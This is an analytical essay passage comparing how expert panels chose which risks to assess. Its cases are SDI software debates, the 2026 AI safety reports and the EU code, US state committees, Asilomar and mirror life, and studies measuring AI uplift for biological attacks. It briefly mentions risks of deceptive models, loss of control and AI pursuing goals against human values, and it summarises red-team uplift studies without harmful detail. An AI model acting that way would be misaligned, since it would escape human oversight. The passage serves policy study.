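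An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this independence. Suppose that 1,000 warheads meet three layers of defence and each layer stops 80 per cent of those that reach it. If the layers fail independently, the number that get through is

1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 8.

Now suppose there is also a one-in-ten chance that a shared software fault disables all three layers. The expected number becomes

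(0.9 × 8) + (0.1 × 1,000) = 107.2.

Better weapons would do little about the second figure, because nearly all of it comes from the shared fault.

Parnas had already argued that engineers could not count on failures being independent. In his experience, software tolerated failures only under certain conditions, including that the failures were unlikely and statistically independent, and he thought missile defence met none of these conditions. The Eastport group replied, in effect, that designers could create more independence than he assumed. Looser connections would stop some errors from spreading, but if every satellite ran the same program, an unfamiliar enemy decoy could lead them all to make the same mistake even without communicating.

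The two sides also had different success criteria. Parnas took Reagan's words literally and asked for extremely high confidence that the system would work when needed. The Eastport group did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, and it considered a later system good enough if no Soviet planner could be reasonably sure that an attack would succeed, which is a much easier test to pass.

Later experience with the Patriot, a smaller system that defends against shorter-range missiles, gives Parnas some support. In the Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, Slayton reports that it had intercepted six targets on a test range before the 1991 Gulf War but missed at least 28 out of 29 in combat. A timing error that grew when the computer ran for days caused it to miss a missile that killed 28 Americans at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The corrected software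 arrived a day later. In 2003, according to the army, an improved Patriot stopped all nine missiles heading for places it was defending, though Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft. So developers can improve such software through use in war, but a defence against a full nuclear attack would have to work the first time it was used.

### Was it really discipline?

The SDI case is a seriously flawed comparison between disciplines because the two professions answered different questions. The APS wrote its own terms of reference, which focused on beams and components. SDIO asked the computing panel to devise a response to the battle-management problem and recommend research, a task that more or less assumed a response existed. When Parnas resigned, some who disagreed with him made the same point, saying that the panel's purpose was to explore problems and try to solve them, according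 to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*.

Parnas and the Eastport group make a better-controlled comparison because they shared a field and a mandate. They disagreed about whether anyone could build trustworthy software, but both discussed errors, testing and the structure of programs, and neither discussed the brightness of lasers. This suggests that scientists' discipline influenced which issues they discussed more than what they concluded.

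The physicists' debate followed a similar pattern. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, wrote a paper that was optimistic about beam weapons and critical of the APS study. In Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel (1987), he and the study's two chairmen argued over ten technical issues. Still, Slayton concludes in *Speaking as scientists* that physicists found some consensus around natural laws, while computer professionals remained divided between theory and practice.

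John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, insisted in his notes *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science rules out checking even the most complex programs. That may be true, but Parnas hadn't claimed there was such a law. Parnas had argued from what engineers could do in practice, while McCarthy was asking for the kind of proof a physicist might give.

McCarthy also thought the critics' real motive was political. In a July 1985 letter, he accused them of speaking beyond their competence to help the campaign against SDI (McCarthy, 1985). There was such a campaign, and Slayton's *Discursive Choices* describes a nationwide boycott in which scientists refused Star Wars research money. Political sympathies also predict some verdicts fairly well. Time's *A panel shoots down Star Wars* reported that by 1984 two Pentagon commissions had endorsed the idea of missile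 defence, while the Union of Concerned Scientists, which supported a freeze on nuclear weapons, had rejected it.

Politics explains Parnas's position less well. He said he had no objection to weapons development in general, and he had consulted for the navy for years. He also had no obvious financial reason to object, since the panel paid $1,000 a day, as he recalled in *SDI* (Parnas, 1988). The Eastport members who stayed had defence ties too, and two worked for the Office of Naval Research. People who hoped for more SDI work may have found it easier to be optimistic, but there is no direct evidence that this decided anyone's view.

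The physicists' employers are also an imperfect guide to their views. Canavan's optimism fits his employer, but the APS group included staff from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory and from Sandia, another nuclear weapons laboratory, and it still reached a cautious conclusion. The government's influence is clearer in what the public could read. According to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*, SDIO considered roughly half of the draft classified, and the group negotiated for months over deletions. Webber fairly criticises Slayton for leaving funding and lobbying out of her analysis. A repertoire can explain why advisers argued about lasers or software, but not who paid for the studies or chose their writers.

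## How do AI panels decide which risks to assess?

Each panel in the missile-defence studies looked mainly at the part of the problem described in its terms of reference. AI panels often have more room to choose, because general-purpose AI can affect anything from medical translation to weapons research, and no panel can assess all of it. Two international assessments published five months apart in 2026 cover quite different sets of risks, although the same scientist helped lead both.

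Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. It covers eight risks, six of which concern misuse or malfunction. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. That panel's preliminary report, published in July, covers seven domains, from AI science to child safety. The differences between the two reports suggest that the chair's training alone doesn't determine what a panel assesses.

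### What governments asked for

The Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI. According to the British government's page on the 2025 edition, Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio and provided a secretariat from its own testing institute. The UK government published the interim version in 2024 as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. It covered only general-purpose AI, so its scope would exclude a discriminatory program built only to sort job applications.

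The UN panel has the broader task of synthesising research on AI's opportunities as well as its risks and impacts. It has to present the results at a UN dialogue on AI governance. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, governments promised to create the panel, and the General Assembly did so in 2025 after negotiations between states, according to the United Nations.

Because its mandate excludes military AI, the panel can assess only part of some risks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) listed the misuse of biology and chemistry by non-state groups among the subjects that need better evidence, but treated such misuse as outside its mandate to the extent that it concerns the military. The panel could study a case in which a model helped a member of a terrorist cell design a pathogen, but probably not one in which it helped someone working for an army do the same. Governments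 set this limit when they negotiated the mandate, and there is no biological reason for it.

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Build a shared scientific understanding of advanced AI's capabilities and risks | Synthesise research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts |
| People | A chair, 33 writers, 24 senior advisers and an advisory panel | 40 members, including two co-chairs |
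| Selection | Britain commissioned the chair; over 30 countries and international organisations nominated the advisory panel | Open call, a list from the UN secretary-general, appointment by the General Assembly |
| Stated focus | "Emerging risks" at the frontier of general-purpose AI | Some of the most pressing opportunities and risks, outside the military |
| Subjects covered | Criminal use of AI-generated content; manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks; reliability; loss of control; labour markets; human autonomy | AI science; uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security and environment; human rights, information and democracy; culture, autonomy and child safety; governance and reliability |

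### Who the members are

The UN's open call for its AI scientific panel drew more than 2,600 applications, according to CADE's *UN chief submits list of experts for new global AI scientific panel*. The final list of 40 had to balance regions and sexes as well as expertise. The General Assembly appointed all 40 for a term that began on 12 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

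About 32 of the panel's 40 members work mainly in computing or AI, based on the short biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page. The other eight are two physicists, a journalist, a philosopher, an expert on children's rights, a physician, a specialist in AI governance and a former chief economist of the Singaporean investment fund GIC. The count could shift slightly because some members span fields. For example, one of the computer scientists is also a linguist, and one of the physicists uses AI to study radiation in space. No biography mentions a career in law or climate science, yet the panel reported on human rights and on AI's use of energy and water.

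The Safety Report lists its contributors by employer, so they can't be counted by field in the same way. Of the 33 writers other than Bengio, 14 work at universities and four at research institutes such as France's Inria. Twelve work at think tanks or specialist AI organisations, such as Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI. One works for a British government research agency, and two are independent.

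The senior advisers include experts on social harms, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who helped lead the White House's work on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. But they reviewed drafts, so they probably had less influence than the writers over the choice of subjects. Two other senior advisers, the computer scientists Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also sit on the UN panel.

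The two groups also differ in their ties to industry. None of the Safety Report's writers lists an AI developer as an employer, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reviewed a draft. The UN panel includes employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Its report nevertheless covers more of the harms that these companies' products already cause, even though company staff might be expected to steer a panel away from them.

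### Why the Safety Report narrowed its scope

The 2025 edition of the Safety Report covered bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition dropped all four to focus on "emerging risks", which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) defined as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. In his foreword, Bengio wrote that the change followed extensive consultation. His reasons were that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high and that a narrower report would complement other work, including that of the UN panel.

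The first reason is sensible, but it doesn't explain why some subjects were kept and others dropped, because AI's environmental impact is uncertain too. The UN panel found that there is no standard way to measure and report that impact over a system's whole life, from mining the minerals to scrapping the hardware.

"Emerging" also doesn't cleanly separate the risks that the 2026 edition kept from those it dropped. The edition includes scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, which are well documented and don't require the newest models. It also kept the labour market. One could defend covering job losses but not the environment by arguing that job losses depend on what a model can do, while electricity use depends on how much computing it needs. By that rule, privacy should probably have stayed too, since a more capable model can infer more about a person from scattered facts.

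The Bletchley mandate would have allowed either a narrow or a broad scope. Bengio and colleagues cited the summit declaration's statement that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", but acknowledged that the declaration also recognised wider effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. Not all the governments involved saw safety narrowly. In another foreword to the report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that for his country and the Global South, AI safety was closely tied to inclusion.

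The wish to complement the UN panel explains more about the change in scope, because it accounts for the timing. The Safety Report was planned from February to July 2025, when governments had already promised to create the panel. But the General Assembly appointed the panel's members only in February 2026, the month the report came out, so the report's writers could only guess how the panel would handle the subjects they left to it.

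They guessed mostly right, since the UN panel reported on discrimination, privacy and the environment, and plans a separate brief on AI and the environment. But copyright has no section in the UN report, and the economic findings mention it only as one of several areas of law that may need deeper study. A government that relied on both 2026 assessments would learn little about whether developers may train models on copyrighted books.

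The division of labour was also one-sided. The UN panel covered frontier risks, including cyberattacks, deceptive models and loss of control, rather than leaving them to the Safety Report, which it cited as a source. Both bodies also described the evidence dilemma.

### What the UN panel gained and lost by going wider

Because the UN panel covered a broad range of subjects, its report treats each in less detail than the Safety Report does. The panel published its report about three months after its first meeting, having met once in person, for three days, and over 60 times online. Its findings on seven domains take up about 18 pages, or roughly two and a half each. The Safety Report's chapter on risks has about 52 pages for eight subjects, or six and a half each. Page sizes and layouts differ, so the comparison is rough, but a minister who wants to know how researchers have tested a particular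 danger would usually do better with the Safety Report.

The wider scope did let the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI define some problems differently. One example is machine translation of Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. It has rendered "smallpox" as "syphilis" and a patient's intravenous antibiotics as intravenous insecticides. An engineer could treat this as a reliability problem, measure the error rate and try to lower it. The panel discussed it under culture and individual flourishing, as part of a pattern in which developers serve English and a few other languages well and neglect most of the world's 7,000. On that view, fixing the translation of "smallpox" would solve only a small part of the problem. Governments would also have to ask who pays for data in neglected languages and who decides which languages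 to include.

These choices may reflect the UN staff who helped the panel as well as its members. One member, Sonia Livingstone, studies children's rights online, and the panel's report covers child safety in some detail, including an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images manipulated into sexual deepfakes. Nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies, including three from UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, and two from the UN human rights office. Those agencies would probably have wanted a report on culture and rights whoever the members were.

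Members' disciplines may have had more effect on what the panel emphasised. Its main findings begin with a problem familiar to computer scientists, that AI is advancing faster than anyone can measure it, followed by six difficulties with testing, such as models that have memorised the answers. The central warning on the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The report also covers farming, schools and endangered languages, which that warning does not mention.

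The co-chairs' statements also differed. Bengio, a computer scientist, said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. Ressa, a journalist, said that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A computer scientist might well worry more about how the system behaves and a journalist about the power of the companies behind it, but two people are too few to show this, and each had held strong views on the subject for years.

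### When a list of risks has legal force

In the European Union, the choice of which risks to include affected what companies have to do. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't must show it another way.

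Independent experts led the drafting. The nine who chaired the work on safety and security included Bengio and three people who also contributed to or reviewed the 2026 Safety Report: Daniel Privitera, Marietje Schaake and Markus Anderljung. The chairs were not all computer scientists; Schaake is a former member of the European Parliament, and Anderljung is a policy researcher.

The code names four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess:

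- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

The first draft, in November 2024, had also included large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, the experts had moved it to a list of further risks that developers could choose to consider. Civil-society groups objected, and Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, withdrew from the process.

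Each side could find support in the Act. Its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, which favours the critics. But it also requires the risk to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and biased software existed long before those models. Supporters of the short list could therefore argue that discrimination belonged under other parts of the law. The critics could reply that the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that general-purpose models may pose.

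The final code is a compromise. Signatories must consider fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks beyond the four it names. But a developer must assess its model for cyberattacks even if it thinks the risk is small, whereas it can consider discrimination and stop there if it decides the risk isn't systemic. Developers are therefore likely to produce much more evidence about the four named risks, and later panels that review existing research will have more to report about them.

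### What American state committees left out

American states have set up their own AI committees, which chose differently from the EU's experts. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) searched all 50 states for committees created by the legislature or executive and found 31, of which 18 had published a report. They wanted to compare the committees' concerns with those of scholars of human-computer interaction (HCI), who study how people use computers and are affected by them.

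They first scored how fully each report discussed AI's benefits and risks in nine areas. A report received no points if it didn't mention them, one for a brief mention and two for a substantial discussion, so the 18 reports together could score at most 36 for benefits and 36 for risks in each area. The reports scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks in government services, and 23 and 17 in health. No report mentioned any risk from AI in agriculture.

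The researchers then checked every risk in the reports against the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts over 700 risks from 65 documents into 24 categories. They compared the share of those documents that mentioned each kind of risk with the share of committee reports that did. The researchers marked five gaps as statistically significant, and these ran in both directions:

| Risk | Documents in the repository | State committee reports |
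|---|---|---|
| AI pursues goals that conflict with human goals or values | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| AI works less well for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |

The study's text gives 13 per cent for cyberattacks and weapons, but the 16 per cent in its table fits three reports out of 18. With so few reports, one more mention would change a figure by over five percentage points, so the gap in transparency may not mean much. The absence of AI with conflicting goals is harder to put down to chance. If each report had independently had a 48 per cent chance of mentioning it, the probability that none of them would is

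0.52¹⁸ ≈ 0.000008, or less than one in 100,000.

The study is weaker evidence about HCI. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledged that the repository is not from that field but used it because it covers related subjects and sorts them into clear categories. Its documents also exist largely to classify AI risks, so they would naturally mention more kinds of risk than the committee reports, some of which were only five pages long. The comparison shows how state committees differ from people who catalogue AI risks professionally, some of whom may be unfamiliar with HCI research.

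The committees' tasks probably explain much of the difference. Fifteen of the 18 reports listed responsible governance as a purpose, 11 listed economic growth and ten listed better government services. A state that plans to buy software for its benefits office has an obvious reason to ask whether it works equally well for everyone. It has less reason to ask whether a future model might escape human control, particularly if its officials assume that the federal government is responsible for that risk. Oregon's committee had the even narrower task of examining definitions of AI that lawmakers could use.

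The choice of participants may also have affected what the committees wrote. Of the 35 outsiders who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Such a mix could help explain why committees wrote more about benefits, but not why half of them discussed unequal performance, a topic that does not help companies sell AI. The study did not compare participants' academic fields, so it cannot show whether a committee with more computer scientists would have written about loss of control.

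### Mandate, membership or judgement?

Comparing the two editions of the Safety Report is more useful than comparing the Safety Report with the UN panel. The scope narrowed between 2025 and 2026 while the chair and the Bletchley mandate stayed the same, so neither Bengio's training nor the mandate can explain the change. Some of the writers may have changed, and their preferences may have had some influence. But the most visible difference was that governments had promised another body to deal with the wider subjects, and Bengio gave this as a reason for the narrower scope.

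The UN panel's scope came more from its mandate. Its members came mostly from computing, yet they wrote about schools, farms and children because governments had asked them to cover opportunities and impacts as well as risks. But the mandate did not list the seven domains or require the panel to begin its findings with problems of measurement.

The EU's AI Act mentioned both fundamental rights and high-impact capabilities, but left the expert drafters to decide how much weight to give each. Their work on frontier risks may have made the four named dangers seem the obvious ones, but governments had been discussing similar dangers since the Bletchley summit. Drafts and minutes that recorded who proposed each risk, and who wanted to remove it, would show how the experts' disciplines influenced their choices better than the finished lists do.

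## What happens when scientists define a hazard their own field could create?

In February 1975, a group of molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to judge the dangers of their own experiments, whereas most members of the AI panels assess systems that other people build. The experiments used recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. Nobody understood the technique better than these biologists, but most of them also wanted to keep using it.

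### How Asilomar became a meeting about accidents

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join bacterial genes to the DNA of a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned him to object because he feared such viruses might also cause cancer in people. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts this episode and adds that many molecular biologists had only rudimentary training in handling dangerous microbes or in how microbes live in nature.

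Three years later Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers to defer certain experiments until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. They also called for an international meeting to review the science and discuss how to deal with the hazards. Berg then chaired the committee that organised the meeting, so the scientists largely set its mandate themselves.

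Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* gives a count of 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. The organisers invited people chosen by the session chairmen, people doing or considering recombinant DNA research, and experts who could help assess the hazards. They did not seek official government representatives.

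The programme included a session on ethical and legal concerns about the research itself, but the organisers left out the ethics of engineering plants, animals and people. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that the omission was "deliberate", partly because there was too little time and partly because such uses were still speculative.

The organisers also excluded biological weapons. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), they knew that many participants were worried about biological warfare, but expected the subject to provoke alarmist reactions. They said the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered biological warfare. The historian Matthew Cobb points out in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) that the Soviet Union had signed that treaty but had recently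 begun a secret weapons programme, and that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved.

The biologists' training may have made laboratory accidents the easiest hazard to discuss, but it doesn't explain why they excluded weapons, which many of them already worried about.

### Matching containment to risk

The meeting's success criterion was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels of containment, each adding precautions to the one before.

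| Level of risk | Which experiments? | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Researchers can assess the hazard accurately and expect it to be very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | The experiment makes a new kind of organism, but available evidence suggests it is not much more harmful or harder to treat | No pipetting by mouth, entry for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
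| Moderate | The organism might cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, filters, lower air pressure inside the room, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | The damage could be severe | Air locks, showers, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested bacteria whose growth researchers can confine to the laboratory |

Participants thought a few experiments too dangerous for any existing laboratory and asked researchers not to do them yet.

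The last two levels combined physical barriers with biological ones. Molecular biologists could alter bacteria so that they survived poorly outside the laboratory, and the statement predicted that this would make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". Participants held extra workshops during free time at the meeting to design such bacteria. Molecular biologists could therefore build much of the safeguard against a possible hazard their own field had created, at least while the problem was accidental escape.

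Its members were less well equipped to estimate the risk. The statement said that estimates would be "intuitive at first" and that scientists knew little about how laboratory bacteria survived outside the laboratory. Molecular biologists did not generally do the experiments needed to find out, so the statement called for joint research with specialists in infection and microbial ecology. A laboratory could satisfy the meeting's success criterion and still be unsafe if the risk estimate was wrong.

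The molecular biologists also disagreed with one another. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter, but by the time of the meeting he thought there was no danger. He heckled the others, saying they couldn't even measure the risks. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, had warned beforehand that accidents in this field could replicate themselves. On the last day the participants debated a draft and voted by show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could continue under suitable containment.

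### The organisers' defence

In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) defended the narrow agenda on practical grounds. The participants had three days to decide whether researchers could safely go ahead with experiments they were already planning. The other questions could wait until they became "imminent and estimable".

Much of what happened next supports him. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American agency that funded much of the research, issued strict guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as researchers learned more about the modified organisms. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and some high-school pupils were doing them in class. Berg and Singer wrote that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health.

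A simplified calculation shows how much this record can prove. Suppose there had been a million identical, independent experiments and no accidents. The highest accident risk per experiment, p, that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record is given by

(1 − p)^1,000,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 in a million.

That is reassuring about routine laboratory work, although real experiments vary and people might miss some accidents. It is weaker evidence that the rules prevented harm. Berg and Singer accepted that the scientists who had seen no risk turned out to be right, so there may have been little harm to prevent. The best argument for the rules is that nobody could have known this in 1975, and regulators could loosen them once they knew.

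The scientists agreed among themselves much faster than they persuaded everyone else. Berg's claim that they had settled the issue before an entrenched opposition could develop therefore needs more qualification. Fredrickson, who directed NIH during the dispute, described half a decade of recriminations, in which legislators drafted bills to govern laboratories and opponents asked courts to forbid the experiments. Congress, however, passed no restrictive national law.

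### The critics' case

Susan Wright, who has written extensively on the early politics of gene cloning, thinks the organisers narrowed the agenda for political reasons. In an email quoted in Wain-Hobson's *Spineless. Again*, she called the conference "an inherently political event", designed to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls. She argues that the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses because those would have raised more fundamental questions. Wain-Hobson writes for Biosafety Now, a campaign group to which Wright belongs. But Berg himself wrote that participants had a stake in not "leaving the rules for conducting the research to be set by others", which fits her argument.

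Sheila Jasanoff, J. Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha made a broader criticism in *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015). They argued that the Asilomar scientists had narrowed the question to the risks they knew best, and that the public then had to defer to experts about what was at stake. *CRISPR Democracy* quoted Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The later conflict over genetically modified crops reopened many subjects that had been left out at Asilomar, including the effects on farmers and who would own the technology.

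They overstated one part of the case when they wrote that the difference between laboratory and industrial scale did not enter the discussion. The conference's summary statement treated large-scale work as riskier and recommended that researchers defer some of it. It also warned of serious longer-term problems in industry, medicine and agriculture. The participants had noticed these problems but postponed them, and later decision-makers were free to take them up.

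*Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that self-regulation may have won scientists autonomy in the short run but ultimately produced "reactive distrust". Berg, by contrast, thought scientists gained the public's trust because they had raised the alarm about their own work. That trust also depended on the public not knowing that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on a key technique, which Berg was horrified to discover a few weeks before the meeting. Cobb thinks that if this had come out at the time, people would have seen the attempt at self-regulation as a way to get rich.

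### Fifty years later

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. They came from 25 countries, according to Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), and included social scientists, policymakers, activists and members of Indigenous communities. The programme covered biological weapons, AI in biotechnology, synthetic cells, releases into the environment and public involvement.

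Participants in the wider meeting found it harder to decide anything. They eventually published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only a tenth of them. Richard Roberts, a Nobel laureate who had also attended in 1975, found the new meeting too diffuse. Despite the meeting's breadth, participants said little about one topic the organisers had explicitly raised, gain-of-function research, in which virologists study how dangerous viruses might become. Cobb suggests that this was partly because the meeting concentrated on technology with commercial uses.

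Scientists, however, broadly agreed that mirror life should not be created. Wain-Hobson, a critic of gain-of-function research, attributes the difference partly to NIH, whose leaders had taken a position on virus research but not on mirror life. If he is right, people may find it easier to condemn a hazard when neither their current work nor their funder's reputation depends on it.

### The warning about mirror life

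Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses. In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) warned in the journal Science that such organisms could be extremely dangerous. Two of the 38 authors later wrote in Think Global Health that scientists might be able to build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years, and that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology.

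Synthetic biologists, who design and build living systems, can judge how close anyone is to making a mirror bacterium. They are less qualified to say whether one would survive in nature or how the immune system would respond to it. The mirror-life group therefore included immunologists, such as Yasmine Belkaid and Ruslan Medzhitov, and the microbial ecologist James Tiedje. These specialists worked together before the group made its recommendation, whereas the molecular biologists in 1975 had recommended this kind of collaboration for later research.

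*Policy Forum* (2024), a summary of the article, reports that the researchers were at first sceptical that mirror bacteria could pose such major risks, but became deeply concerned as the work went on. People who might have built the organisms signed a conclusion that went against their earlier research plans, though the joint paper cannot show which specialists changed whose minds.

The mirror-life group also chose a stricter success criterion than the one set at Asilomar in 1975, which let most experiments proceed if the containment was good enough. The group said that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe, though it thought this would have little effect on beneficial research. The criterion may have been stricter partly because more disciplines were involved, but the expected severity of the harm may also have contributed, as may the fact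 that no existing industry depended on the outcome.

The group asked others to scrutinise its findings and published a longer technical report. *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* announced follow-up meetings for 2025 in France, Manchester and Singapore. CSPO, a science-policy consortium, held a workshop on how governance could keep up "without overhyping risks or stifling beneficial work", and scheduled a session for alternative perspectives. Like the appeals from Asilomar, these discussions could influence funders and governments but could not themselves forbid anyone to do the research.

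### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Writers on AI often look back to this history. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* presents Luis Campos, who organised the 2025 meeting, as an expert on what people governing AI might learn from an early public hearing about recombinant DNA. Berg doubted that the Asilomar model could be extended even within biology. He thought it would fail where economic self-interest or deep conflicts over values were involved, and frontier AI involves both.

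The molecular biologists were able to pause because everyone did. Their moratorium lasted about seven months, in a field that relied heavily on public money. An AI developer can also stop training a model, but its competitors may continue. Open models have caught up with closed ones within months on cyber tests, so a company that paused alone could soon lose its lead. Mirror life is the easiest of the three to stop because nobody can make it yet.

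The researchers also differ in how much they would lose by stopping. Most participants in 1975 had careers at stake, and a few companies had sent scientists, but the biotechnology industry had hardly begun. The leading AI developers already sell their models, and some of the scientists who advise governments run those companies. Cobb concludes that societies should debate a technology before it is commercialized, and that it is already too late to do much to restrict AI development. He may be too pessimistic, since governments do regulate profitable industries, although they face better-funded opposition when they do.

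Outsiders can check some claims about AI more directly than claims about mirror life, because AI models already exist. A government institute can run its own tests, and anyone can examine an open model. But Britain's AI Security Institute needs developers' cooperation to test closed models before release. After 1975, by contrast, researchers in many laboratories worked with recombinant DNA, and their findings gave regulators reasons to relax the rules.

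The comparison works least well for containment. The Asilomar rules were meant to keep organisms inside a laboratory, while companies build AI models for millions of people to use. Releasing a model is more like planting a modified crop, a problem that the Asilomar conference postponed. AI researchers also have no established equivalent of the weakened bacteria.

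## What counts as evidence that AI makes biological attacks easier?

Researchers disagree about which data would show whether AI makes biological attacks easier, though they have much more data than the biologists at Asilomar, who in 1975 had to estimate the danger of their own experiments largely by intuition. Most researchers want to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with their other resources alone. If 10 in 100 people succeed with only the internet and 15 in 100 succeed when they also have a model, the uplift is five percentage points, or a factor of 1.5.

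Researchers can't use a real attack to test whether AI makes attacks easier, so they use substitutes. They give models exam questions, ask experts to grade plans for imaginary attacks, watch novices work in a laboratory, or study what real attackers lacked. The results have been mixed.

### Exam questions

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in April 2025, consists of questions about solving practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes tests of a newer model, puts the full set at 279 questions, 172 of which need images. Experts scored 21.1 per cent on the other 107. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that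 evaluates AI models.

That result worried many people, but a model can beat most virologists on such a hard test and still get more than half the answers wrong. A good score also doesn't show that a novice could use the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar gap in medicine, where leading models pass exams but in one study gave potentially harmful answers to 19 per cent of questions.

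Question sets suit AI developers because they can be reused on every new model, and developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The tests also gave some reassurance while models scored below experts. METR argues that they can no longer rule out danger now that models score above experts.

Researchers can test novices working with a model instead of testing the model alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, using eight sets of computer-based problems and allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. But models working alone often did better than novices using them. A test of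 the model alone may therefore overstate what a typical novice gets out of it, while the novices' scores understate what a more skilful user could get.

### Plans for imaginary attacks

Security researchers often use red teams, groups that play the enemy to find weaknesses. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, applied this method to chatbots. According to RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), experts played malicious groups planning a hypothetical attack, some with only the internet and others with a chatbot as well.

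Across 15 teams, the chatbot made no statistically significant difference to how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). If chatbots had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 64% of the time. With so few teams, one unusually able group could shift the average, and the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Walsh (2024) warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists against treating this study and another early experiment as definitive. The models also dated from summer 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

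*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) reports a larger planning study. People with a little scientific training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group used a model from the start, and another used only public tools. A third group wrote plans without a model and revised them with one the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. They rated some model-assisted plans as equivalent to expert instruction, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks.

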